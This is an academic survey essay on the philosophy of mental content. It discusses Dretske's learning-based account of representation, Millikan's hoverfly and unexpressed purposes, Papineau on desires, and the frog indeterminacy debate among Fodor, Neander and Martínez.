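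| Stage | Chance that the light is on, given C | Chance that a press brings food, given C | Chance of a press in a minute with C | Chance of a press in a minute without C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| Early in training | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.30 | 0.05 |
| After training | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.90 | 0.05 |
| After training, with a torch | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.90 | 0.05 |

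The first column doesn't change during training, although the third changes a great deal. Dretske's account depends on this because the stable relation between C and the light helps to explain the new relation between C and pressing. If C had been correlated with the fan instead, the same training wouldn't have made C cause the animal to press the lever.

In the last row, someone shines a torch into the box while the light is off, and the torch causes a fifth of the occurrences of C. In those cases C doesn't indicate that the light is on, but it still has the function of indicating this because of the rat's training. It therefore misrepresents the light as being on, and the rat presses the lever and gets nothing.

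The example also suggests that Dretske's definition of indication is stricter than learning requires. Suppose that in training the light had been on 95 per cent of the time when the rat was in state C, and 5 per cent of the time when it was not. Presses would then have brought food in 95 per cent of cases with C and 5 per cent without it, and the rat would surely have learned almost as well. Lockery and Stich describe indication as a strong correlation, which is all that the learning in this example needs.

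They also asked whether nervous systems contain anything like Dretske's C and M and the selective connection between them. In 1989 neurobiologists could say little about how animals learn from the results of their own actions, so Lockery and Stich looked at a simpler kind of learning in the sea slug *Aplysia*. When something touches its siphon, a fleshy spout, the slug pulls in its gill. Sensory neurons in the siphon connect directly to the motor neurons that move the gill. When experimenters repeatedly paired activity in one of these sensory neurons with a shock to the tail, the gill came to respond more strongly to that neuron, but not to another siphon neuron that they hadn't paired with shock. Physiologists traced the change to the connection between the sensory neuron and the motor neuron.

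This fits Dretske's picture well. Learning strengthened one of several connections, and which one depended on which touch had been paired with the shock. The connection already existed in a weaker form, but Dretske's account doesn't require learning to create connections. The fit is incomplete, though, because the shock came regardless of what the slug did, whereas the rat has to press the lever to get its food.

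### Why reflexes are different

The state that makes a person blink indicates a looming object, but Dretske denies that this fact explains why she blinks. Her genes produced the connection between that state and her eyelids, and would have done so even if nothing had ever come near her face. The rat differs because its connection could form only if the rat's own state correlated with the light.

An obvious reply is that she has those genes because similar states in her ancestors indicated approaching objects. Dretske's answer draws on the philosopher of biology Elliott Sober's claim that natural selection explains the make-up of populations but not the traits of individuals. Suppose a school lets children into a room only if they can read. The rule explains why everyone in the room can read, but not why Sam, who is in the room, can read. We would explain that by his lessons. On Sober's view,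 selection similarly explains why the human population consists of people who blink, while an individual's genes and development explain why she blinks.

Sober's opponents think that selection does more than let some individuals through. Karen Neander argues that selection is cumulative. A complex trait needs many mutations, and selection spreads the early ones, which makes a later one more likely to occur in an animal that can benefit from it. If the next useful mutation occurs in one birth in a million, it is very unlikely to occur among ten newborn carriers of the earlier ones, but it has almost a one in ten chance of occurring among 100,000. Selection therefore helps to produce new traits, whereas the rule for admission to the classroom does not help anyone learn to read.

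Sober's side can accept much of this. Birch (2012) explains in *The negative view of natural selection* that their view allows selection to explain why a type of trait arises in a population, and denies only that it explains why a particular individual has the trait. Denis Walsh and Joel Pust later strengthened the argument for this denial. If selection had gone differently, this woman's ancestors would have been different people, and many philosophers think that nobody could have had different ancestors. On that view, she would not have existed without that history of selection, so selection can't make the difference between her blinking and not blinking. Birch replies that the argument relies on a faulty test of what is relevant to an explanation. He also finds it surprising that what natural selection can explain should depend on a metaphysical claim about a person's origins.

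In *Organismic Traits and the Explanatory Scope of Natural Selection*, Cheng thinks the two sides are partly answering different questions. One side wants to explain the whole fact that an individual has a trait, while the other wants to explain why this individual has the trait rather than lacking it. Both questions are legitimate, but Cheng thinks Sober's claim, even properly understood, is false as a general rule. Cheng's exceptions are symbiosis, gene-level selection and gene transfer between organisms. For example, a bacterium can take up a gene from a neighbour during its lifetime, and selection may explain why there were neighbours with that gene.

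If Sober is wrong, Dretske loses his main reason for treating reflexes differently. His account of learning would be unaffected, because the problem about ancestors doesn't arise for the rat, which existed before training and could have lived its whole life without connecting C to the lever. According to *A role for representations in inflexible behavior*, some philosophers deny that information helps explain why the pupil contracts in bright light, while others are more willing to say that it does. Dretske didn't deny that evolved states can represent things, and he later used such states in his account of conscious experience.

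### Can the past explain a movement now?

The trained rat's present brain is enough to make it press the lever. If an exact copy of the rat came into existence by accident, as the lions did in Boorse's example, it would press just as readily. The rat's history therefore seems to play no part in causing the press. Dretske can accept this about the triggering cause. He is trying to explain why the rat's brain responds to the light by making the rat press, and a past event can explain that, just as an electrician's visit last year can explain why a switch works the hall light.

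Ludwig raises an objection that this reply doesn't answer. On Dretske's own theory, C acquires the function of indicating the light only when learning has connected it to pressing because it indicated the light. By then C already causes pressing, so having that function can't explain why it does. C came to cause pressing because it indicated the light during training, before it represented anything. Its content therefore can't explain the behaviour in the way Dretske claims.

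The connection between C and pressing has to be maintained, since the rat would eventually stop pressing if the food stopped coming. C's continued correlation with the light maintains it. One might argue that C's content also helps explain why C still causes pressing a month later, when it has already acquired that content, but the content does nothing that the correlation doesn't already do.

Ludwig reports that Dretske gave a different reply in 1991, at a meeting of the Society for Philosophy and Psychology. Dretske said that citing what a state represents is a way of pointing to the earlier facts that were the causes, even if the content itself isn't one of those facts. Ludwig asks why we shouldn't then just cite the earlier facts. He adds that Dretske can't solve the problem by identifying content with past indication, because almost anything that has lasted for a while has indicated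 something. Dretske also has to say that the indication explained a connection, and Ludwig objects that the fact that one thing explains another isn't one of the causes.

Hofmann and Schulte (2014) take the objection further in *The structuring causes of behavior*. They argue that facts about information are better candidates for structuring causes than facts about meaning, but that the real structuring causes are facts about what actually occurred together. The rat shows why this is plausible. Suppose C had no reliable connection with the light but, by luck, coincided with it on every occasion that mattered in training. The rat would have learned just the same, because the actual coincidences affected its brain and the probability of 1 in Dretske's definition did not.

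Dretske's defenders could reply that such luck is very rare. In nearly every real case, C and the light kept occurring together because C was reliable, so its reliability explains the coincidences and, through them, the connection. This seems right, but it places indication one step further back in the explanation than the coincidences, and content further back still. I think the objection succeeds against the claim that content causes behaviour. It doesn't affect the weaker claim that a past relation between an inner state and the world can explain why the state now controls a movement.

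Ludwig points out that neurophysiology can explain how a connection formed as well as how it operates now. That doesn't seem enough for neuroscience to take over the modest claim too, because we couldn't learn from a description of the changes in the rat's brain alone that food came only when the light was on. Lockery and Stich imagine identical twin rats, only one of which presses the lever when the light comes on. They say that explaining the difference requires the history of each rat and of the environment it learned in.

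### The wiring and the individual act

*Can mental representations be triggering causes?* (2003) describes another widespread criticism of Dretske's book, that he explained the wrong thing. He explained why a type of inner state causes one type of movement rather than another. His critics wanted to know how a state's content plays a part each time the state causes a particular movement. The rat's training explains its tendency to press when the light is on, but the training is the same for every press, so it can't explain why the rat pressed at ten past three.

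Dretske's definition of behaviour provides part of an answer. If each press is a process in which C causes M, then explaining why C causes M explains something about each press. The light coming on at ten past three explains when the rat pressed, and the training explains why it responded by pressing. Dividing the explanation this way seems reasonable for a habit. *Can mental representations be triggering causes?* tries to go further, arguing that Dretske's non-reductive view of behaviour can be extended to mental states themselves.

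Human actions are harder to fit into this scheme, because most of them aren't habits. Ludwig's example is someone who believes you have insulted him. He may do nothing if he is timid, or insult you back, hit you or start planning your downfall if he is easily angered, and next week the same belief may lead him to do something else. Dretske's account ties the content of a state to the movement it was first recruited to cause. If the state later causes a different movement, the original training doesn't explain that movement.

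Dretske could say that learning gives a belief a role rather than tying it to one movement, so that what the belief causes depends on the person's other beliefs and desires. But then the rat is no longer a good model. Reward strengthened a connection between one of the rat's states and one movement, and it isn't clear how reward could give a state a role that depends on the contents of all the others. Ludwig doubts that there is any coherent substitute for simple reinforcement. Fred may never have looked for a beer in this kitchen before, and Dretske's theory doesn't yet explain how Fred's past learning leads him to look there.

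### Whether the explanation gives the learner's reasons

When we explain an action by someone's reasons, we usually identify its causes and show what could be said for it from that person's point of view. Fred's trip to the kitchen, for example, makes sense given what he wants and believes. Ludwig doubts that Dretske's account covers how reasons make sense of an action, and cites Dennis Stampe, who raised the issue in 1990.

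The rat doesn't have to know that food depends on the light. It only needs a nervous system in which reward strengthens the right connection, as reward also does in some forms of machine learning. The light and its past relation to food explain the pressing, and in that sense we can call the light the reason why the rat presses. Calling the light the rat's reason for pressing is a further claim.

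It can even be unclear what the learner has learned. Monarch butterflies store a foul-tasting substance from the milkweed they eat, and a bird that eats one soon learns to avoid them. Viceroy butterflies look like monarchs but taste fine, and the bird avoids them too. Lockery and Stich ask whether the bird's inner state now represents monarchs, foul-tasting monarchs, or anything that is a monarch or a viceroy. They think that by Dretske's criterion it must represent foul-tasting monarchs, because only those punished the bird. But by the same reasoning, if a rat gets food for only some of its presses while the light is on, its state represents only the flashes of light that came with food. Lockery and Stich find this absurd, since the rat clearly learns about the light in general. If the state instead represents everything that sets it off, the disjunction problem returns, and the bird can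 never be mistaken.

Human beliefs make much finer distinctions than an animal's simple ones. Oedipus believed that marrying Jocasta would be a good idea but not that marrying his mother would be, although Jocasta was his mother. Lockery and Stich report that for Dretske the main difference is that humans have many more beliefs, in a richer network. They aren't convinced, because many coarse states don't obviously add up to a fine one.

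Ludwig also thinks that Dretske has misunderstood what people want when they ask for reasons. If you ask why someone opened a window, you aren't asking how she learned to open windows. Ludwig thinks that even if you became convinced she had existed for only five minutes, you would still say that she opened it because she wanted fresh air. Dretske would have to deny that she had any such reason, since she has no history of learning. Ludwig concedes that one could object that the example assumes what it is meant to prove, but he takes how easily we imagine it as some evidence against Dretske.

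Dretske's defenders can reply that people often have reasons they can't state. The fielder runs back because the ball is going over her head, and she would say so. But she wouldn't give the changing angle of her gaze as a reason, even if a state that indicates this angle had come to influence her running speed through years of practice. Dretske's account does explain why that state affects how she runs, and experiments on conditioning without awareness can test whether people learn other things in the same way. In her case, the account gives a reason why she runs as she does, though she might be surprised to learn of it from a psychologist.

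## Purposes the agent does not represent, 1984 to 2004

Dretske tried to explain an animal's behaviour by what its inner states indicate, such as the presence of a light. Behaviour such as a blink can also have a purpose that no state of the animal represents. From 1984 onwards, Millikan argued that all purposes, including those that people form deliberately, depend on purposes of this kind. She developed the argument most fully using the example of a fly.

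### The hoverfly's rule

Males of many hoverfly species spend much of the day hovering in one spot, ready to dart after any female that passes. Millikan (1990), in *Truth Rules, Hoverflies, and the Kripke-Wittgenstein Paradox*, takes the case from the biologists Collett and Land. The male doesn't turn towards the female and follow her. He turns away and accelerates in a straight line that should meet her path. This works because females vary so little. They are all about the same size, so he first detects them at about the same distance, 0.7 metres. They cruise at about 8 metres per second, and he accelerates at a constant 30 to 35 metres per second squared. Given these figures, geometry settles how far he has to turn:

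turn = angle of the image − (angular velocity of the image ÷ 10) ± 180°

The angle is the distance in degrees between the target's image and the centre of his retina. The velocity is in degrees per second, and both are positive in one direction and negative in the other. If the image is 60 degrees to one side and moving further out at 100 degrees per second, the sum is 60 − 10 − 180 = −130, so he should turn 130 degrees the other way.

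Millikan calls this the proximal hoverfly rule, because it concerns only how the male responds to a moving spot on his retina. According to Collett and Land, he follows it whether he has seen a female, another male, a dried pea or a flying block of wood. In doing so, he sometimes also conforms to a distal rule, which is to catch any female he sees. A healthy male nearly always follows the proximal rule, but whether he conforms to the distal one also depends on the wind, the female's size and speed, and perhaps whether she is willing. Male houseflies have the same distal rule but a different proximal one, since they track the female instead of plotting a course to meet her.

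Millikan thinks it very unlikely that the male hoverfly calculates with an inner representation of the rule he follows. He inherited a mechanism that spread partly because it made his ancestors conform to the rule, which brought them to females. Millikan thinks this history is enough to make conforming to the rule one of his purposes, which she calls an unexpressed purpose. On her theory of content, some state in him may well represent where the female is, but nothing in him has to represent the rule.

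### Having a purpose, representing it and merely conforming

The fly is part of Millikan's answer to a puzzle that Saul Kripke published in 1982 and attributed to Wittgenstein. Suppose a woman has never added numbers as large as 57. Her past answers all fit addition, but they also fit "quus", an invented operation that gives the sum of two numbers if both are below 57 and gives 5 otherwise. The puzzle is what makes 125, rather than 5, the answer she ought to give to 68 + 57, by her own understanding of "plus". Her dispositions can't settle this, because people are disposed to make mistakes. An instruction she gives herself can't settle it either, because she would have to interpret it, and any instruction for interpreting it would raise the same problem.

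Millikan concludes that the purposes people represent to themselves must depend on purposes they don't represent. Someone following a recipe, for example, has to react to the words in the right way. A second recipe for reading the first wouldn't explain how she does this, because she would have to react to its words in the right way too.

An agent can follow a rule on purpose by representing it, as the cook does, or by having the purpose of conforming to it without representing it, as the hoverfly does. Behaviour can also merely coincide with a rule. If a gust of wind turns a male hoverfly to exactly the right heading, he has done what the rule requires, but only by accident, because his ancestors didn't succeed that way. A purpose also differs from a disposition. Every hoverfly is disposed to squash when stepped on, though that isn't one of its purposes, and turning by the formula is still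 one of a blind male's purposes even though he has no disposition to do it.

Millikan then invents a counterpart to "quus", the quoverfly rule, which is the same as the proximal rule except that the male should stay where he is if the image is moving in a certain direction at between 500 and 510 degrees per second. If no female has ever flown past at an angle that produced such an image, both rules fit every successful chase in the history of the species. Millikan says that the male has the purpose of following only the proximal rule, because the exception does not help explain how his ancestors caught females. She compares this to her coat, which is red and fur-lined but keeps her warm because of the lining.

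Yablo (2011), in *Naturalistic Reduction*, asks why the quoverfly rule isn't explanatory. The question is fair, since no response to an image at 505 degrees per second ever helped a hoverfly to mate, and the history seems just as compatible with a rule that doesn't mention such speeds. Millikan's answer depends on treating the exception as an addition to a simpler rule. She admits that this assumes a real difference between natural and artificially constructed properties, which she doesn't try to defend in the paper. Given that assumption, her answer is plausible, because the geometry that explains successful chases at 490 and 520 degrees per second also covers 505.

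She also considers a harder version, in which the mechanism is built so that every normal male has a blind spot for these speeds. The quoverfly rule then fits both everything that males do and everything that worked in the past. Millikan replies that staying put never helped any hoverfly reproduce, so it can't be the male's purpose. That seems right. It is less clear that he has the purpose of turning at those speeds, as she also claims, since no male has ever done it. Someone could say that he has no purpose at those speeds. Millikan can't easily accept this, because her solution to Kripke's puzzle needs a person's purposes to cover sums that nobody has yet done.

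A fourth rule, which Millikan calls the overkill rule, very accurately describes what males do. The rule is to dart after anything that passes and takes up about half a degree on the retina, which would include pebbles and distant birds.

| Rule | How well males conform | Does conforming to it explain why ancestors reproduced? |
|---|---|---|
| Proximal: turn by the formula | Very well | Yes |
| Distal: catch any female you see | Often badly | Yes |
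| Quoverfly: turn by the formula, except at 500 to 510 degrees per second | Very well, if they have the blind spot | No |
| Overkill: chase anything of about the right apparent size | Very well | No |

The male hoverfly's only purposes here are to follow the proximal and distal rules, so another rule can describe his behaviour almost perfectly without being one he has the purpose of following. When he chases a distant bird, he is following the proximal rule competently, but it is an accident that he is chasing a bird.

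### Purposes an animal learns

Animals that learn can acquire purposes that no member of their species has had before. Millikan's example comes from John Garcia's studies of rats. A rat that falls ill within a few hours of eating a food later avoids anything that tastes the same, but not foods that only look the same or the place where it ate. The rat seems to have an inborn mechanism whose function is to stop it eating whatever tastes like food it ate before falling ill. If it falls ill after eating soap, it acquires the purpose of avoiding things that taste like soap, even if no other rat has ever been ill after eating soap. This purpose is a derived function, like that of a chameleon's new colour.

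Such a purpose needn't benefit the animal. If an infection caused the illness, avoiding soap doesn't protect the rat. A rat that learned to avoid corn in the same way could starve with corn in front of it, and avoiding corn would still be one of its purposes. The purpose also needn't be natural in the everyday sense. A circus poodle riding a bicycle gets its dinner using the same general abilities its ancestors used to get theirs, and it makes the audience laugh only by accident.

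Learning a purpose doesn't involve representing it either. Millikan, in *Varieties of Purposive Behavior*, imagines that someone rewards her blinks with a smile, so that she blinks more often. Her blinking now has the purpose of producing smiles. But she doesn't blink because she thinks of this purpose, "either consciously or unconsciously". It would therefore be a mistake to say that she unconsciously wants the smile and blinks to get it. (Whether people do pick up habits like this without noticing is a question for experiments.)

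An animal can respond to a cue it represents without representing what its response is for. Dretske's claim that the trained rat represents the light is therefore compatible with Millikan's example, because the light is the cue for the rat's behaviour, while the smile is the result of the behaviour Millikan describes.

In Millikan's view, an animal represents the purpose only if it has an inner model of the goal and uses that model to reach it. Trakakis, in a review of Millikan's *Varieties of Meaning*, reports her view that an animal without such models can't tell whether or when it has reached its goal. *Some Thoughts on Millikan's Varieties of Meaning*, a set of lecture notes on the book, gives the *Sphex* wasp as one of her examples of animals that keep repeating the same ineffective behaviour. By contrast, a person who wanted the smile and had a model of it could notice that blinking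 had stopped working and try telling a joke.

### Which movements count as behaviour

Most true descriptions of an animal's movements are no use to anyone studying its behaviour. In *Varieties of Purposive Behavior*, Millikan describes a mouse called Amos running across her kitchen floor, away from a cat. He is also running towards a broom, towards London, between a black square on the linoleum and a tomato stain, and thirteen times as fast as the second hand of the clock. Scientists need only the description that mentions the cat.

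Millikan counts a movement as behaviour only under a description that gives it a biological purpose. The systems that make Amos run, for example, exist because they took his ancestors away from predators, not because they took them towards large cities. Regularity is not enough. Hearts regularly make noise, and Amos briefly untangles his eyelashes from his eyebrows every time he blinks, but neither effect is a biological purpose.

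By-products are not behaviour in this sense. Coughing is probably behaviour, because coughs have helped animals survive, but the sound of a cough is probably just a by-product. The knee jerk isn't behaviour either, because it has no function that Millikan knows of. The fielder is behaving when she runs back for the ball. Keeping the angle of her gaze rising at a decreasing rate is also part of her behaviour, assuming that learning preserved the skill because it had this effect, although she would never describe it that way.

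Under this definition, behaviour can have a correct description that the agent doesn't know and might reject. The correct description also depends on claims about the past, which can be wrong. Millikan mentions the biologist Colin Beer, who struggled to work out which parts of the calls and displays of laughing gulls were the real behaviour. She thinks that researchers rely on assumptions about function whether they admit it or not, and that those who don't make these assumptions explicit are likely to imagine what they themselves would be doing if they moved like the animal.

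By-products can matter even though the definition leaves them out. A hoverfly that darts off may attract a bird that would otherwise have missed him. Being eaten was not the purpose of anything he did, but an explanation of his death has to include the darting.

### Conflicts within one person

*Varieties of Meaning* (2004), which Millikan based on lectures she gave in Paris in 2002, begins with someone trying not to blink. In another review of the book, Raiskums (2005) says that Millikan first describes the intention not to blink as a purpose of the whole person and the blink reflex as having a lower-level, "subpersonal" purpose. She then argues that no interesting theoretical line divides the two. Millikan holds that both purposes come from some form of selection, so neither is more real than the other, whereas most people would say that the intention is a real purpose and that the reflex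 has one only figuratively.

Her examples can be combined. Suppose a doctor is about to put drops in a woman's eye. The approaching drop triggers her blink reflex. She also has a habit of blinking, which she picked up because her husband smiles when she does it, and he is in the room. But she intends to keep her eyes open. The reflex gets its purpose from natural selection, the habit from conditioning, and the intention from her reasoning about what the doctor has told her. Whether she blinks depends on her nerves and muscles, and the outcome won't show which purpose was really hers.

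Conflicts like this are possible because a mechanism that evolved to help an animal reproduce may sometimes produce something that doesn't. People probably like sweet food because it nourished their ancestors. Someone who now eats too much sugar may intend to stop, using reasoning that also evolved, and still crave it. *Some Thoughts on Millikan's Varieties of Meaning* points out that she can learn why the craving evolved without any change in what she wants. Becoming aware of one's breathing doesn't change what breathing is for, either, and people smile and greet one another without knowing all the purposes this serves. On Millikan's view, then, a purpose doesn't depend on the agent's awareness of it.

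She also thinks that customs and ideas can have purposes of their own, because people copy some of them more than others. Following Richard Dawkins, she calls these memes. A greeting may have spread because it helped people coordinate. Coordination would then be its purpose, even if everyone who used the greeting had some other reason. The lecture notes raise a problem about astrology, which may have no purpose except to be copied. If being copied counts as a purpose, every custom has that purpose, and citing it explains very little about any of them.

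Millikan argues in *On the Rumored Takeover by the Genes and the Memes* that an evolutionary explanation of a trait such as the craving can't conflict with a description of what happens in the woman's brain. The trait's history explains why she has it, and therefore what its functions are, while physiology explains how the trait performs them.

### Papineau on what a desire is for

David Papineau applies the idea of selected effects directly to desires. In his theory, the content of a desire is the effect it has the function of producing. A desire is for water, for example, because its function is to get water into the body. Papineau (2016), in *Teleosemantics*, treats desires as consumers in Millikan's sense, since they use information about the world to obtain particular things, such as water, sex or social esteem.

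Hunger shows why this account needs refining. Natural selection favoured hunger because hungry animals ate, and because those that ate absorbed nutrients, survived and had offspring. Hunger was useful for all of these effects, so it needs to be clear why it is a desire for food and not a desire to have children.

Papineau replies that only a desire's specific function counts, an idea he takes from Neander. The heart pumps blood, which helps to circulate oxygen and keep the animal alive. If the lungs fail, oxygen won't circulate even though the heart is doing its job. The heart's specific function is therefore pumping, the most immediate effect it is supposed to have as one part of the circulatory system. Papineau argues that the desire for water has similarly done its job once the water is in the body, even if the stomach isn't working and the water does no good. A man whose gut can't absorb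 food has satisfied his hunger when he has eaten, although he may still starve, and a couple who use contraception can satisfy a desire for sex.

This deals well with the effects that come after eating, but the effects that come before it are more difficult. Hunger makes a woman walk to the kitchen before it makes her eat, so walking to the kitchen is a more immediate effect. Papineau could answer that hunger leads to different movements on different occasions, and that selection favoured it only because many of them ended in food. That is a good answer, but it relies on the history of selection to identify the right effect, not just on immediacy.

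A craving for something sweet is harder still. A diet drink satisfies it if its specific function is to get the person to consume whatever tastes sweet, but not if its function is to get sugar into the body. Asking whether the craving is at fault doesn't help, because the error could lie in the person's sense of taste. Someone who drinks white spirit believing it is water hasn't satisfied her desire for water, although nothing was wrong with the desire. So Papineau's criterion explains why hunger isn't a desire for offspring, but it may not settle exactly what a craving is for.

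Papineau also allows a belief to have a function unrelated to its content. He supposes, without claiming it is true, that most people overestimate their social standing because this keeps them from withdrawing and makes them more enterprising. Such a belief would serve this function because it was false. It would still have the ordinary function of guiding people towards what they want, which requires it to be true. For example, someone who enters a popularity contest to win $100 won't get the money by overestimating her popularity. Papineau bases the belief's content on the ordinary function. Keeping a person enterprising would then be a purpose that neither the belief nor anything else in that person has to represent.

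### Whether these purposes belong to the agent

One could object that the purpose of a blink belongs to the reflex and not to the person. Millikan addresses this only briefly in the hoverfly paper, where she says that conforming to the proximal rule is a purpose of the mechanism, "hence of the hoverfly". By the same reasoning, a person has the purpose of filtering her blood, because her kidneys do. Millikan seems willing to accept this, since she holds that a person's purposes consist only of the purposes of her parts and the way selection has made those parts work together.

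*Purposes, Parts, and Persons* argues against her that there are interesting distinctions between kinds of purpose. Biologists distinguish proximate explanations, which concern how a trait works now, from ultimate explanations, which concern why it evolved. According to the article, intentions and the neural mechanisms behind them plausibly both have selected functions. But it argues that an agent's intentions are purposeful in the proximate sense and the mechanisms only in the ultimate sense, so the purposes of the intentions don't reduce to those of the mechanisms.

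Millikan's argument about instructions doesn't refute this. It shows that a person who follows an instruction must have some purpose she doesn't represent, but not that the functions of her kidneys are also her purposes. Her other argument is that human intentions must be a kind of biological purpose, because otherwise belief, desire and inference would be accidental by-products of systems that evolved for something else. That is a good reason to think that forming and carrying out intentions has a function. But a camera, to use the lecture notes' example, doesn't have the purpose of taking any particular picture, and a general ability to form intentions doesn't have the purpose of, say, buying a phone. Millikan needs derived functions to get from the purpose of the general ability to the purpose of a particular intention.

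The woman at the doctor's illustrates the critics' point, because her intention to keep her eyes open depends on her beliefs in a way that the reflex does not. She will give up the intention if she notices that the doctor has picked up the wrong bottle, but telling her that the drops are harmless won't stop the reflex. Millikan can agree, because in *Varieties of Purposive Behavior* she says that intentional purposes work through inner representations, and that humans combine beliefs and desires in new ways to form intentions. She only has to deny that intentions and reflexes have purposes for fundamentally different reasons.

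That position is consistent, but critics can still reasonably distinguish purposes that could have changed with a person's beliefs from those that could not. When we ask what someone was trying to do, we usually mean the first kind. For example, a man who takes a second slice of cake is not secretly trying to store energy, even if that is why people like cake.

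## The dispute over which content a history of selection fixes, 1990 to 2022

Papineau's theory doesn't clearly settle whether a craving for something sweet is for sweetness or for sugar. Since 1990 philosophers have argued about this kind of problem mostly using the example of the frog *Rana pipiens*, which shoots out its tongue at small, dark things that move through its field of view. In the wild these are often flies, so the frog gets a meal, but it will also snap at a passing pellet.

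Some state in the frog's brain links what it sees to the snap. The state might represent a fly, food, or only something small, dark and moving. Bergman (2021), in *Should the teleosemanticist be afraid of semantic indeterminacy?*, points out that nobody thinks it represents pellets, even though a pellet can reliably trigger it. Teleosemantics can explain why, since snapping at pellets never benefited frogs. But snapping at flies did, and a fly is both food and something small, dark and moving. Whether the frog is wrong about the pellet depends on which of these its state represents.

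### Why the history allows several answers

Jerry Fodor raised one version of the problem in 1990. Suppose, unrealistically, that in the frogs' surroundings all flies were small, dark and moving, and nothing else was. Snapping at flies and snapping at small, dark, moving things helped frogs equally, because they were the same snaps. We can therefore describe the function of the frog's detector either way. Fodor objected that if the content depends on which description someone chooses, the theory hasn't explained content in natural terms.

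According to *On Several Misuses of Sober's Selection for/Selection of Distinction* (Artiga, 2011), the most common reply uses Elliott Sober's distinction between selection *for* a property and selection *of* the things that have it. Hearts that thump were selected, but only for pumping. The distinction rules out properties that made no difference to survival. It doesn't obviously help with the frog, because both properties of its target made a difference. Being small, dark and moving made the target visible, and being nutritious made it worth catching.

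Karen Neander described this harder version of the problem in 1995, using an imaginary population of antelopes. A change in the shape of their haemoglobin lets them take up more oxygen, so they can move to higher ground with richer summer pasture. They are then better fed, resist disease better and have more offspring. Selection favoured the new shape for all of these effects, each of which led to the next. Similarly, selection favoured the frog's detector because it responded to small, dark, moving things, which helped the frog catch them, which fed it. Fodor's problem would disappear if enough flies were pale or enough specks were not flies, but Neander's would remain because every step in the sequence would still have contributed to the detector's selection.

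The frog tracks small, dark, moving things to catch flies, and catches flies to get food, so one can order the candidate contents from small, dark, moving things to flies to food. Neander calls contents "low" if they are close to what the animal detects and "high" if they are close to what benefits it.

Martínez's *Teleosemantics and Indeterminacy* uses probability theory to show why selection doesn't distinguish between these contents. His example is an imaginary creature that grabs orange, round things, most of which are peaches, but the calculation works equally well for frogs. Suppose a frog snaps 100 times at small, dark, moving things, of which 80 are flies. Each snap uses one unit of energy and each fly provides ten. If we call the detector a fly detector, it was right 80 times, for a gain of 9 units each time, and wrong 20 times, for a loss of 1 each time. The total is 720 − 20 =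 700. If we call it a detector of small, dark, moving things, it was right all 100 times, for an average gain of 7, and the total is again 700. The lower content makes the frog right more often but lowers the average gain from being right, and selection responds to the total, which is the same either way.

Philosophers have given four main answers:

| Content of the frog's state | Who defends it | Is snapping at a pellet an error? | What explains that snap? |
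|---|---|---|---|
| There is frog food here | Millikan | Yes | The frog falsely represents food |
| There is something small, dark and moving here | Neander | No | The frog correctly represents the kind of thing it is built to snap at |
| There is a fly here | Martínez, Artiga | Yes | The frog falsely represents a fly |
| No single content | Dennett, Papineau in 1998, Bergman | On some of its contents but not on others | Several contents, each useful for a different question |

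### Frog food and the crow

Millikan's answer follows from her view that content depends on what the consumer of a representation needs. The consumer here is the mechanism that shoots out the tongue, and its function is to feed the frog. In a passage that Martínez quotes, she writes that the systems that respond to the signal "don't care at all" whether it corresponds to anything black or specklike, only whether it corresponds to frog food. Her answer also deals with Dretske's problem of distal content. The state isn't about the light from a fly or the image on the frog's retina, because neither ever fed a frog.

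But frogs needed more than food to survive, since an infected fly or a nearby crow might have killed them. Neander argued that, on Millikan's theory, the frog's state should therefore mean that there is uninfected food with no crow about. She made the same point about the male hoverfly. He passed on his genes only by catching females that were fertile and lived long enough to lay eggs, so on that theory he would misrepresent whenever he chased a female that a bat was about to eat.

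Millikan replied that the producer of a representation must also have the function of making it correspond to its content, and so must respond to signs of what it represents. She held that a male hoverfly's eyes pick up no signs of fertility. Martínez doubts that this is true on any reasonable definition of a sign. Suppose 1,000 specks pass a male, of which 100 are females and 90 are fertile females, and his detector responds to 200 specks, including all the females. A speck chosen at random has a 9 per cent chance of being a fertile female, but one that sets off the detector has a 45 per cent chance, so the detector carries information about fertile females.

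Millikan instead considers only females, 90 per cent of which are fertile whether or not the detector responds, so its response adds nothing about fertility. That is correct, and it reflects the male's inability to tell fertile females from infertile ones. But the same comparison would also exclude food from the content of the frog's state. Among small, dark, moving things, that state doesn't raise the chance of food, because the frog responds to all of them. To keep food in the content and fertility out, Millikan needs a reason to start from a different sort of class for the frog than for the fly. When Martínez put his objection to her, she suggested that she might accept "fertile female" but nothing more specific. He answers that the detector's response also raises the chance of there being a fertile female which will survive to lay eggs.

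In 2016 Papineau tried to stop the content from growing by again appealing to specific functions. He argued that the tongue mechanism's own job is to catch flying insects, while other parts of the frog digest them, so the state represents a flying insect. Bergman asks why the mechanism's job isn't to catch non-poisonous flying insects, since no other part of the frog has the job of checking for poison.

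### Neander's causal theory

Neander, whose theory reached its full form in a 2017 book, begins with what sensory systems respond to. In her sense, a system responds to something when that thing causes it to do something else, as red in front of an eye causes the visual system to go into a certain state. A representation is about whatever the system has the function of responding to by producing it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy sets out her theory for sensory representations roughly as follows. Let R be a representation that a sensory system S produces, let C be a candidate for its content, and let P be something closer to the animal in the causal chain from C to R, such as light reflected from C. Then R means that C is present, and not that P is present, if:

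1. selection favoured S for producing R in response to C; and
2. if selection favoured S for producing R in response to both C and P, it favoured the response to P because this was a means of responding to C, and not the other way round.

Neander also requires the relations among representations to resemble the relations among the things they represent, but the dispute about the frog depends on the two clauses.

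The first clause excludes food. A normal frog's visual system responds in the same way to any two specks that look and move alike, so their nutritional value has no effect on whether it produces R. Selection can favour a system only for something that earlier systems of that type did, so it can't have favoured this one for sensitivity to nutritional value, which no frog's visual system had. The nutritional value of flies does explain why responding to small, dark, moving things benefited frogs, but on Neander's view that fact belongs to the background to selection and isn't part of the content. The same argument excludes infections and crows, and it excludes flies as such, because being a fly affects the frog's eye only through how the fly looks and moves.

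The second clause excludes light, because the frog's visual system responds to patterns of light as a means of responding to things in front of the frog, and not the other way round.

Neander's theory still allows the frog to make mistakes. A frog with damage to its thalamus, a relay region in the brain, will try to catch an experimenter's hand or even its own legs. If a large, looming hand produces R, then R is false. A healthy frog that snaps at a pellet makes no mistake, and Neander thinks it would be strange to say it does, because every part of the frog is working as it should. People often make mistakes when nothing in them is malfunctioning, but she attributes this to learning and inference, which can reach a false conclusion by sound methods, whereas the frog's response is presumably hard-wired.

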